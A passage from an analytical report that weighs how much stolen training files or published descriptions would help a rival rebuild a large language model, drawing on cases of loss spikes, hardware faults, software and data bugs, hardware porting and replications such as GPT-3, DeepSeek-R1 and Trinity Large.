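A forecast like these could help a rival notice early that its run was doing worse than it should, but it assumes that training stays stable. Delphi's recipe already included QK-norm and an optimizer that stops the main weight matrices from growing. Its largest model also trained on only about 25 tokens per parameter, compared with about 200 for Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, and the whole run was less than a quarter as long as the one that led to Marin's bad spike. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the series, notes that the recipe is meant for getting the lowest loss from a given amount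 of compute, not for the longer training used to make small models that need little compute to run. Delphi shows that an experienced team with a stable recipe can predict its results very accurately, but it doesn't test whether anyone could have foreseen the spikes at 32 billion parameters.

### Finding a fix and copying one

Most of the effort in these cases went into discovering what was wrong. Marin's engineers trained on 2.68 trillion tokens and tried several repairs before they added QK-norm, and they learned that they needed z-loss only after two failed experiments and detailed measurements. Kimi's engineers had to invent QK-Clip. Someone who copies the resulting recipes gets QK-norm as an architectural setting, z-loss as a coefficient, and QK-Clip as a threshold and a few lines of code. These fixes work even if the person copying them has never heard of the problems, just as the early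 laser builders benefited from a short wire whose importance they didn't know. A recent recipe would contain years of other people's solutions, so the troubles of OPT-175B are a poor guide to what a rival using one would face.

The protection is weaker if the rival changes something. A different attention design broke the borrowed version of QK-Clip, and a different execution mode in one engine was enough to make reinforcement learning collapse. A newcomer might also leave out a safeguard that seems unnecessary, as Marin's engineers did at first when they omitted z-loss to keep things simple.

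Some remedies also require decisions during the run, such as how far to rewind and when to lower the learning rate. A rival can copy the rule PaLM's engineers followed, but must still judge whether a particular spike calls for it. The harm from a wrong judgement depends largely on whether a good checkpoint exists. Marin's engineers misjudged their spikes for tens of thousands of steps but lost little compute, because they could go back and change the model.

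## Faults in machines, training code and data

Engineers can see a loss spike on a graph even if they can't explain it. Other faults stop the run, slow it down, or make the model worse while the graph looks normal. Crashes are very common, but large companies have automated most of the response to them. Silent faults are more dangerous for a rival with a stolen recipe, because the rival may notice them only if it knows how good its model should be at each point in training.

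### Crashes

In most large runs, every chip must finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next, so one broken chip stops thousands of others. The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models, the largest of which it trained on about 16,000 chips. Over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Only 47 of the interruptions were planned, and Meta put about 78% of the rest down to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, which works out at roughly one every four hours. (Later papers often give 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all the interruptions, including the planned ones.)

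Staff had to do significant manual work only three times. Software handled the other interruptions, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. A simple estimate shows why automation matters so much:

share of time lost ≈ (T/2 + R) / M

A training run loses about (T/2 + R)/M of its time to crashes, where T is the time between checkpoints, R is the time it takes to restart, and M is the average time between failures. T is halved because a crash can come at any point between two saves, so it wastes half a checkpoint interval on average. Meta's run failed every 3.1 hours, not counting planned stops. At that rate, a run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and restarts in ten minutes loses about 8% of its time. If someone has to restart it by hand and takes two hours, it loses about two-thirds.

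Smaller clusters fail less often. At Meta's rate, a job on 480 chips would stop every four or five days. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports a similar rate for an open 65-billion-parameter model, whose developers had hardware trouble almost every week on a cluster of that size. They kept four spare servers, and when a main server failed, they swapped in a spare and resumed from the latest checkpoint.

Teams without such arrangements have more work to do. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training on a new cluster, not yet in normal use, where the team had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption. It notes that a standard feature of the cluster's scheduling software can automate much of this. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs that used 941 chips on average, found that 89.9% of the failures required someone to go through the logs in detail. Meta's three manual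 interventions therefore reflect very good tools, which not every operator has.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, describes its training tools in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the tools kept training productive for 97% of the time over three months on 9,600 chips. They also detected 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one. These counts presumably cover many jobs, since they are too high for one. The tools detected the failures without a clear signal by watching for sudden fivefold increases in the loss or the gradient. By the time these increases appeared, the fault was already affecting the model.

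A competent rival could set up spare servers and automatic restarts without stolen documents. The working files might include better recovery software than the rival could write quickly, but the rival would still have to adapt it to its own cluster.

### Slowdowns

A chip doesn't have to break to hold up the others. If t₁ to t_n are the times that n chips need for their shares of a step, the step takes

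t = max(t₁, …, t_n)

One chip in 10,000 that runs 20% slow makes the whole run 20% slower. Ordinary health checks mostly test whether a chip works correctly, and *GUARD*, a paper on finding slow machines, warns that they often miss slow chips. Network congestion can also slow a run. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a study in which 40 to 50% of large training jobs had network slowdowns, averaging 15 to 35%. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day because the chips ran more slowly in the midday heat.

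Within hours of launching SmolLM3 on 384 chips, Hugging Face's engineers saw the number of tokens processed per second fall sharply, though the trial runs had been fine. They suspected the hardware, and their monitoring showed that the drop coincided with slow disk reads. They had put 24 terabytes of training data on storage shared with other teams. There was not enough room, so the storage system was moving parts of the dataset elsewhere during the run. The engineers copied the data to every server's own drives. A replacement server would have needed an hour and a half to copy it, so they also kept a spare with the data already loaded.

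The drops continued and became sharper. The engineers reproduced them on each single server they tried, which ruled out a faulty machine. When they cut the planned length of the run from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the drops became smaller. This suggested that the problem was in the data loader, the program that feeds text to the chips. It was building a very large index, and the run had far more planned steps than any trial. The team replaced it with the loader from their previous model, SmolLM2.

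The loss then looked noisier. The new loader took sequences from each document in order, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill an entire batch. The engineers thought of this quickly because they had found a similar shuffling bug a few years earlier. They shuffled the data in about an hour and relaunched.

A rival with the final code would have avoided both loader problems, but it could still have overfilled its own storage. If it had run into the loader problems, a full archive might have contained a report of the old shuffling bug, but a newcomer would have had to think to look for it. An archive would be more immediately useful for its record of normal values. Hugging Face expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second, evidently per chip, and treated any sustained change as a warning. A rival with the same chips could use that figure directly.

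### Chips that calculate wrongly

Some faulty chips keep running but occasionally return a wrong number. Engineers call this silent data corruption because nothing reports an error and the calculation continues with the wrong number. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two early figures: Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two during Gemini's training.

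The best recent measurement comes from ByteDance. For *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues monitored the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents, which they traced to 13 faulty chips. That is about one incident per 2 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 chips. Only three of the 18 led to a visible failure. At this rate, a run as small as SmolLM3's would probably have no incidents, while a three-month run on 10,000 chips would have about eleven.

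Repeating every calculation as a check would double the cost. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, Lei and colleagues used a cheaper test. If C is the product of matrices A and B, then

C·1 = A·(B·1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The left side adds up each row of C, and the right side calculates the same totals without using C. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of C should add up to 1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93. The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which match. If a chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first total would be 42 and the test would catch the error.

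Rounding means the totals rarely match exactly, so the monitoring software adds up the numbers at higher precision than the training uses and repeats any suspicious calculation when the chip would otherwise be idle. It also compares results that the training program already calculates twice to save memory. The team kept the slowdown to 0.86% by checking only a sample of the matrix multiplications.

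Testing the chips beforehand is much less reliable. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty chip, and only one run went wrong. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught two of eight faulty machines. All eight had already passed a strict screening, so the tests would probably do better on machines straight from the factory. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another ByteDance study, examined 23 defective chips and reports that standard tests miss more than 60% of such devices. It also found that chips wear out. A quarter of the faults appeared before the chips went into service, but 40% appeared only about a year after.

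Engineers also cannot rely on the software's usual alarms, which check for infinite or undefined numbers. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of an NVIDIA chip. Only 1.01% of the resulting silent errors appeared as infinite or undefined numbers.

Faulty servers usually do little damage to the model. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests, and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy server. The loss was nearly identical on every server, although the models' weights gradually diverged. The team then trained an existing model further on sets of questions, and most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy one's. Their answers differed from the healthy server's no more than if the team had changed the order of the training data. But on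 one server the loss spiked near the end of training on a reading test, and the finished model got every question wrong, while the healthy server's model got 90.8% right. These were short runs on single servers, so they can't show how much damage builds up over months.

The effect may also depend on where the error occurs. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately corrupted numbers in two models of about 130 million parameters. Errors in the queries and keys of the attention mechanism barely changed the loss at the time but raised the final loss the most. Errors in most other places caused larger jumps in the loss that faded. The errors engineers are least likely to notice on the loss curve could therefore be the most harmful, though nobody has repeated this experiment on a large model.

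The bigger problem is often the time it takes to find the faulty chip. Zheng and colleagues describe a run whose loss suddenly spiked. The engineers restarted it from the same checkpoint and it spiked again, but the next two attempts went smoothly. Over ten attempts, the spike appeared only some of the time and at different steps, a pattern that a bug in the code would be unlikely to cause. Hardware faults are rare, so engineers usually blame the software first and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a chip goes wrong in only one replay in 10,000, finding it by the usual method would take about three times as much compute as the training run itself.

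Their solution is to make training fully repeatable, so that healthy chips give exactly the same result from the same input. They then run the suspect step on two groups of chips and look for the first difference, which cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. A stolen set of working files might include a tool of this kind, and a rival without one could build its own from the published descriptions. Without such a tool, the rival would be even more likely than the original team to blame the software, because it would also wonder whether it had misunderstood the recipe.

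### Bugs in the code

After SmolLM3's relaunch, the loss fell smoothly for two days, and the logs showed no sign of a problem. But the team was also testing checkpoints against SmolLM2's from the same stage of training, and after about a trillion tokens the new model was doing worse, although it had 3 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion and better data.

The engineers had tested nearly every change between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3. The main exception was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips, while SmolLM2 had fitted on one. The engineers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using the new recipe with and without tensor parallelism, and the split version had a higher loss and did worse on tests.

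The poor results came from the random seed used to set the starting weights. Both chips used the same seed, so the two parts of a layer started with matching weights instead of independent ones. Parts of a network that start out alike tend to learn similar things, which wastes some of the network's capacity. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's number to the seed. They found the bug within a day of noticing the poor results, but they had to start the run again.

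The trial runs had contained the same bug. Engineers use such trials to compare versions of a recipe, so a fault that affects every version equally doesn't show up. The team found this one only because it had a similar model without the fault, and test results from partway through that model's training. Hugging Face advises teams to ask the makers of comparable open models for intermediate checkpoints. A full archive would give a rival an even better comparison, but a published summary usually gives only final scores.

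OpenAI's staff described a different sort of bug in a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5, which the company published in April 2025. Several seemingly unrelated problems appeared early in the training run and persisted. The staff voted on the likeliest cause, and the correct one came last. It was a fault in the summation function of PyTorch, a public software library that much of the industry uses. OpenAI mostly ran its own code and used the library's version only in unusual cases. The fault appeared rarely, depended on the data, and sometimes made the program read from the wrong place in memory. When an engineer fixed it, about 40% of the way through the run, all the problems disappeared.

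Even very experienced staff can misjudge where a bug is. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from a ByteDance run on about a thousand chips. After more than 3,000 steps, an odd gradient set off an alarm. Expert developers spent five days changing settings and repeating experiments without success. The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when two operations finish in the wrong order. It corrupted a few rows of one table when certain rare combinations of tokens came up. At the first affected step, it changed the loss by only about 0.00001.

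Zhou and colleagues found the fault with a tool that records a short fingerprint of the numbers at many points in the calculation. The tool compares the fingerprints from a suspect run with those from a reference run, and the first mismatch shows engineers where to look. It has helped ByteDance diagnose 20 problems, 11 of which had long been unsolved, and cut the typical diagnosis time from days to minutes. The method depends more on having a suitable reference run than on experience with the particular model.

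A rival that copies working files also copies the bugs that the original owners have not found. Most of these are probably tolerable, since the original model worked despite them. The risk increases when the rival changes something, because a combination that triggers a bug might be rare in the original data but common in the rival's.

### Mistakes in the data

After QK-norm stopped the loss spikes in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, the team began the final phase of training, lowering the learning rate and adding better data. The finished model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the team reworded the prompts, the score looked much more reasonable.

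The team found that it had accidentally trained the model on the test questions, which were in a file in one of its mathematics datasets. The engineers had already changed their code to leave that file out, but the cluster was still using a copy of the dataset saved before the change. Training on test questions would normally raise a score, but these copies used a different format from the standard test, which marks each calculation with special tags. The model had become much worse at predicting text that contained the tags.

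There was a second fault in the order of the data. A random order is expensive to store for a very large dataset, so Marin's software calculated each position with a formula:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

The formula (a × i + b) mod N gives the dataset position of the item read at step i, counting from 0. N is the number of items, a and b are fixed numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If N is 10, a is 3 and b is 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. Every item appears exactly once if a and N have no common factor greater than 1. But if N is a million and a is 3, the formula steps through the dataset from start to finish three times, so any grouping in the stored data remains.

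The team had already begun to suspect this formula when, near the end of the phase, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there. The loss on separate test text didn't change. If the model had become unstable, both losses should have changed, so the engineers concluded that the training data had shifted. They switched to a Feistel shuffle, which splits the binary form of each position in two and mixes the halves repeatedly. This method also takes little compute, but it scatters the data much better.

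The team repeated the entire final phase with the new shuffle and different mathematics data, and later added a dataset of Python code. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, and the score on a programming test rose from 29.3% to 42.7%. It isn't possible to say how much each change contributed. The team kept the earlier phases, so most of the finished model's training still used the weak shuffle. Evidently the fault was worth fixing but did not ruin the model.

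The stale copy is the harder case for someone working from documents, because the code was correct and matched what the engineers intended. A rival that ran the same code on fresh data would have avoided the fault, but one that also stole the prepared data would have inherited it and could not have found it by reading the code.

Some data faults never get fixed. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI explains that it tried to remove training text that overlapped with its planned tests, but a bug made the filter miss some of it. Training the model again would have cost too much, so OpenAI compared the model's scores on all the questions with its scores on questions that had no overlap. It found little difference for most tests, and marked or left out the doubtful results. An exact copy of the recipe would reproduce the bug, but this would hardly matter to a rival, because the bug made the model's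 abilities harder to measure without doing the model much harm.

Test scores can also miss a data fault. Hugging Face's engineers found one by chatting with SmolLM3 while they were preparing it for use as an assistant. Their software had deleted all system messages, the instructions that tell an assistant how to behave, from the training examples.

The working files of a finished model would protect a copier from most of these software and data faults, but from few of the hardware ones:

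| Fault | Known cost | Would the final working files prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's interruptions | Under 10% of training time | No, but they may include recovery software |
| Silent data corruption | Usually small, but days or weeks if engineers blame the code | No, but they may include detection software |
| SmolLM3's overfilled storage | A delay at launch | Only if the rival's storage is similar |
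| SmolLM3's data loaders | A delay at launch | Yes |
| SmolLM3's repeated seed | 1 trillion tokens | Yes |
| GPT-4.5's summation bug | Not disclosed | Yes, if they include the repaired library |
| ByteDance's race condition | Five days of experts' time | Yes |
| Marin's test questions and weak shuffle | 1.07 trillion tokens in total | Yes, with freshly prepared data |
| GPT-3's filter | None in compute, because OpenAI did not retrain | Only if someone later corrected the code |

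A published summary would prevent far fewer of these faults. An ordinary technical report would not mention how the software sets its random seed on each chip, so a rival that wrote its own training code could easily make the same mistake.

### Moving a recipe to other hardware

A rival may not be able to use the same chips as the original team, and how much this matters depends on how different its own chips are. Marin changed hardware twice during the first phase of its 32-billion-parameter run because the Google chips it was using became harder to get. It first dropped from four groups of chips to three, then moved to an older generation. According to the Google Open Source Blog, the second move needed only a small change to how the software saved memory. Google had already done most of the work, because it made both generations of chip and the software that translated Marin's code for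 them.

Even this easy move left a misleading trace in the records. Marin's engineers cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680 because they needed a number divisible by three while they had three groups of chips, and they later changed it back. Marin's retrospective explains this, but a rival with only the configuration files might have taken the change for a deliberate part of the recipe.

Different hardware also gives slightly different answers, because rounding makes the order of addition matter. In BF16, for example, a chip that adds 1 to 1,000 three times rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the three ones together first, it gets 1,003, which rounds to 1,004. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network's layout altered the loss, because it changed the order in which the chips combined their results. Switching between 64 and 128 chips altered the loss by more than a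 defective chip did. A rival therefore can't expect to match a stolen loss curve exactly, and may struggle to tell a harmless difference from a fault.

Changing the training software causes similar trouble. Zhou and colleagues found that two common training programs followed different rules about which tokens to leave out of the loss. The same recipe would therefore have trained two slightly different models. They also report that moving between GPUs and other kinds of AI chip has caused errors that nobody noticed at the time. ByteDance's teams now use the fingerprinting tool to check such moves. If a rival could rent a few chips of the original type, it could make a similar check by running the stolen code on them and comparing the results with those from its own version.

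The hardest part is usually the kernels, the small programs that carry out each basic operation on a chip. Engineers write them for a particular chip design, and a kernel that is very fast on an NVIDIA chip may not run at all on another company's. The recipe's efficiency depends on them, so a rival with different chips may have to rewrite much of the code it stole.

The best-known example is DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's Ascend chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run for its next model on Ascend chips, even though Huawei had sent a team of engineers to its offices. These people blamed unstable chips, slower connections between them, and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model, which is easier.

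Progress since then has been gradual. In June 2026, according to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, adjusting all of its weights (reported in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is much less work than pretraining, and Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its low-level software packages. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company alone could have made the chips useful for these models, because Huawei knew the hardware and DeepSeek knew what its models needed from it.

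DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model in 2027 mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chip, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) traces the news to a Chinese financial newspaper that cited industry sources, so the plan may change. If it goes ahead, the move will have taken about two years from the first reported failure.

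Huawei was also developing better chips during that time, so not all of it was spent acquiring know-how. But the engineers who failed in 2025 had written the recipe themselves and had Huawei's staff with them. A thief with every document DeepSeek owned at the time would have had at least as much trouble on the same hardware.

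## Attempts to rebuild models from published descriptions

DeepSeek's engineers knew their recipe thoroughly but could not make it work on unfamiliar chips. Teams that try to rebuild another company's model usually have suitable chips but only a published description of it. Most of these descriptions are summaries, so a rival with stolen working files should do at least as well as an equally capable team with only the paper.

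### GPT-3

The best-studied case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The paper gave the architecture and the main training settings, but OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code. In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, investigated who had built similar models and asked some of the engineers how they had done it.

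Meta was the first to announce that it had replicated GPT-3, with OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, with a core team of 11 people, compared with 92 days and 25 people for GPT-3. Most of the 23 months passed before Meta's project began, and four passed between the end of training and the publication of Meta's paper.

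Other companies built comparable models sooner, without setting out to copy GPT-3. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 was published, and Cottier is 90% confident that it was the first model to outperform GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had reportedly raised $34.5 million, had a 178-billion-parameter model after about a year. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it had far more money and chips than AI21. Cottier thinks this was because its researchers were less interested in making language models bigger. The delays therefore depended heavily on who wanted such a model and could pay for it, so they don't measure how long it takes to learn to use a published recipe.

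Gopher is also an imperfect test of what a team can do from documents alone, because Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last author, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push."

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, set out to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed. It began writing the code in December 2020 and finished training the project's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in January 2022. The model had 20 billion parameters, used about 30% as much compute as GPT-3, and performed worse. Two people did most of the work, using chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free. With so little compute, they could not have trained a model of GPT-3's size, however well they understood the recipe. Cottier concluded from all the cases he studied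 that access to compute was the biggest obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, followed by expertise in training large models.

It isn't clear that Meta succeeded either. Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication because it did about as well as GPT-3 on many standard tests. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse. He replied that if he were starting the project again, he probably would not class OPT as a success.

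Those users may have been comparing OPT with a better model than the one in the 2020 paper, because OpenAI had kept improving GPT-3. Cottier thought this mattered little, since Meta had used the original paper's scores for its main comparisons. But his point applies to the test results, and the complaints were about everyday use. The published scores were also an uncertain basis for comparison. On one reading test, Meta's team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score when it ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service.

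### What each kind of document saves

Cottier also estimated how much time or compute different documents had saved these teams, or would have saved them if OpenAI had published more:

| Document | Who benefits | Estimated saving | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer and other settings | A typical team copying GPT-3 | 8% of total compute | 1% to 20% |
| Optimizer and other settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
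| Training code | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Data and the code to process it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

The 8% figure comes from several rough judgements. A researcher at an AI company told Cottier that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's compute, and certainly between 1% and 30%. Cottier settled on 16% for a new model, then halved it because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar published models. For OPT, the saving comes to about $440,000.

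This figure seems small for information that companies now guard closely, but it covers only the search. A team that searched badly and chose too high a learning rate could lose a full-size run, which would cost much more. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own at 20 billion parameters.

Having the training code would have saved EleutherAI about four times as much time as it would have saved Meta. Cottier attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff, who could quickly write or adapt most of what they needed. EleutherAI had to work out how to split a model across many chips, and most of its contributors worked far less than full-time, so a week's work could take them a month.

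The savings are similar, however, as a share of each project. EleutherAI worked on its code for about 14 months, so two months is 14% of the total. Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks, so two weeks is 18%. On these figures, a weaker team gains more time from stolen code mainly because it takes longer to do everything, and it would still finish well after a stronger team with the same code.

No one could rerun either project with different documents, so these are one well-informed person's guesses. They also depend on what was already public. Meta and EleutherAI both used Megatron-LM, free software from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training large models. Sid Black, who did the most work on GPT-NeoX-20B, found it frustrating and slow to modify but was glad to have it because it ran fast. Someone who stole OpenAI's code would probably have had similar trouble adapting it to different hardware.

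By the time of OPT, GPT-3's recipe was also out of date. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula that predicts a model's loss, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.00. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 1.17 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 1.05 × 10²³, a third as many, for the smaller model. A team that followed GPT-3's recipe after March 2022 would therefore have wasted two-thirds of its compute. A rival that spends a year or two learning to use a stolen recipe also risks wasting compute on an outdated method.

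### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method, but not the training code or data. Anyone could therefore use the model, and many teams tried to reproduce the method.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, r_i, which depends mainly on whether the answer is correct. The training software then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

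A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely.

DeepSeek also tried the method on a smaller open model with 32 billion parameters, and reported a score of 47% on a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school students. About two months later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described their attempt to match this result with the same starting model. Their first version, which followed the published method, scored 30%. They said other groups were having similar trouble, and suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. After several changes, which they called DAPO, they reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

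The last of these changes raised the score from 42% to 50%. The researchers' software kept drawing questions until it had a full batch in which every question had both correct and incorrect answers. If every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every A_i in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if every answer is wrong. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time, so without this change less of each batch is useful. The researchers' other changes affected how they treated very long answers and how quickly an unlikely word could become more likely.

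DeepSeek may have used different solutions, but a strong team closed the gap without help from DeepSeek's staff. The team knew something was missing because it had a target score. A team without that figure might have accepted 30% as the best the method could do.

Hugging Face engineers began an open reproduction of R1 within days of its release. By May 2025 they had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched DeepSeek's own model of that size. They had trained it on 350,000 worked solutions written by R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and it let the engineers skip the reinforcement learning that other groups had struggled with. But it requires access to a finished model, which a written recipe doesn't provide.

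One person can accomplish a lot with working files. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri describes applying Hugging Face's open post-training recipe for SmolLM3 to a different model, a one-billion-parameter Llama. The work took one researcher a matter of weeks on a single server with eight chips. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from about 2% to 72%, and about half of that gain came from reinforcement learning. On a test of following instructions exactly, it scored 57%, compared with 47% for Meta's own post-trained version.

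Siri had to depart from the recipe at one stage because the server had too little memory. The original team had trained on examples of up to about 24,000 tokens, but Siri had to drop those longer than about 8,000. After this stage, the score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell from 27% to 21%. Siri suspects that the missing examples distorted the results, but the drop is weak evidence for this because both scores are close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

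The case shows that a detailed public recipe can transfer to another small model, but not that one person could do the same with a model hundreds of times larger, where the work has to run across many servers.

### Trinity Large

Arcee AI's Trinity Large, released in early 2026, is a better test of whether a small company can train a large model using public knowledge. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee writes in *Trinity Large* that it had never pretrained anything remotely like it. The run took 33 days on 2,048 of NVIDIA's B300 chips. Arcee spent $20 million on the whole effort, including salaries and data, and produced four models in six months.

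*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines ideas from many papers rather than copying any one model. These ideas include QK-norm, the Muon optimizer and DeepSeek's arrangement of experts. Arcee's team also looked for clues in other companies' released models. The report notes that its rule for the size of the random starting weights gives 0.006 for a network as wide as DeepSeek-V3, the value DeepSeek used. The team found support for another setting in the files that came with xAI's Grok models.

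Some of what they borrowed didn't work as expected. They used a short pattern from a paper to split long numbers into groups of three digits. The software could take minutes to process a document that contained a very long string of digits, so they replaced the pattern with a three-step procedure that gives the same result. They also tried a published tokenizer that can store several words as one token. It cut the number of tokens in English text by about 29%, but they could not reproduce the improvement in model quality that its inventors had reported, so they went back to an ordinary tokenizer.

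The team first trained two smaller models, with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens each. Both runs went smoothly. But the first few runs of Trinity Large failed because the router began to send too much text to some experts and too little to others. The team measured the problem with a quantity called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (load on the busiest expert − average load) / average load

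If experts process 100 tokens on average and the busiest one processes 300, MaxVio is 2. In the failed runs, MaxVio stayed steady for a while and then suddenly climbed. The loss and test scores stopped improving. The engineers lowered the learning rate, removed weight decay from some parameters, and adjusted a constant that protects against rounding problems. Each change helped for a time, but the problem always came back.

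With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once. These included doubling the number of ordinary layers before the first experts, from three to six, and switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. The team also stopped the model from attending to unrelated documents packed into the same sequence, and added z-loss and a second penalty for uneven use of experts.

The sixth change was a new way of adjusting the bonuses that steer text towards neglected experts. Under the usual rule, the software raises or lowers each bonus by a fixed amount at every step, however small the imbalance. The team suspected that the bonuses could therefore never settle. Its new rule first calculates

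change in bonus = 0.0005 × tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

The output of tanh is close to its input when the input is small, and never exceeds 1. An expert with 10% less work than its share therefore gets about 20% of the largest possible adjustment, and one with half its share gets about 76%. The software then smooths the adjustments by averaging recent ones. An earlier version without the upper limit balanced the experts quickly but later became unstable.

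The next run had balanced experts and no loss spikes. Sirovatka and colleagues did not have time to test the changes separately, so they don't know which ones they needed. Z-loss probably didn't fix the routing, because a bug in the training code had set its strength to zero. The engineers noticed the bug only when the output scores kept growing. They then added z-loss partway through the run, as Marin's engineers had done, but at a hundredth of the planned strength because larger values destabilised the model.

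This first attempt failed by the strict definition, because the engineers had to start again with a different architecture. It probably succeeded by a loose one, because the whole project, including the failed runs, cost $20 million. The engineers didn't need to fully understand the fault to get past it, and a rival that copied the final configuration wouldn't need to either.

Arcee had more help than its size suggests. Sirovatka and Jaghouar both worked at Prime Intellect, a partner company that managed the chips, and another partner, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining data. The base model was competitive with GLM 4.5, a leading open model, but the team had spent most of its time on the cluster on pretraining. After light post-training, the preview version scored 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, below the 69.8% that Arcee AI lists for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

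The published account leaves the size of each pretraining phase uncertain. According to the company's announcement, the three phases used 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. But the technical report gives a ratio of 13 to 4 to 3, which would divide the same total into about 11, 3.4 and 2.6 trillion.

### Stolen files and hired engineers

Public cases of theft provide much less evidence of what a thief can build, because thieves rarely publish their results. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, lists several cases in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to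 leading American AI companies.

In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding copied large volumes of confidential files while working at Google in 2022 and 2023. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, an American law against stealing trade secrets. The conviction does not show whether anyone could have built a working system from the files.

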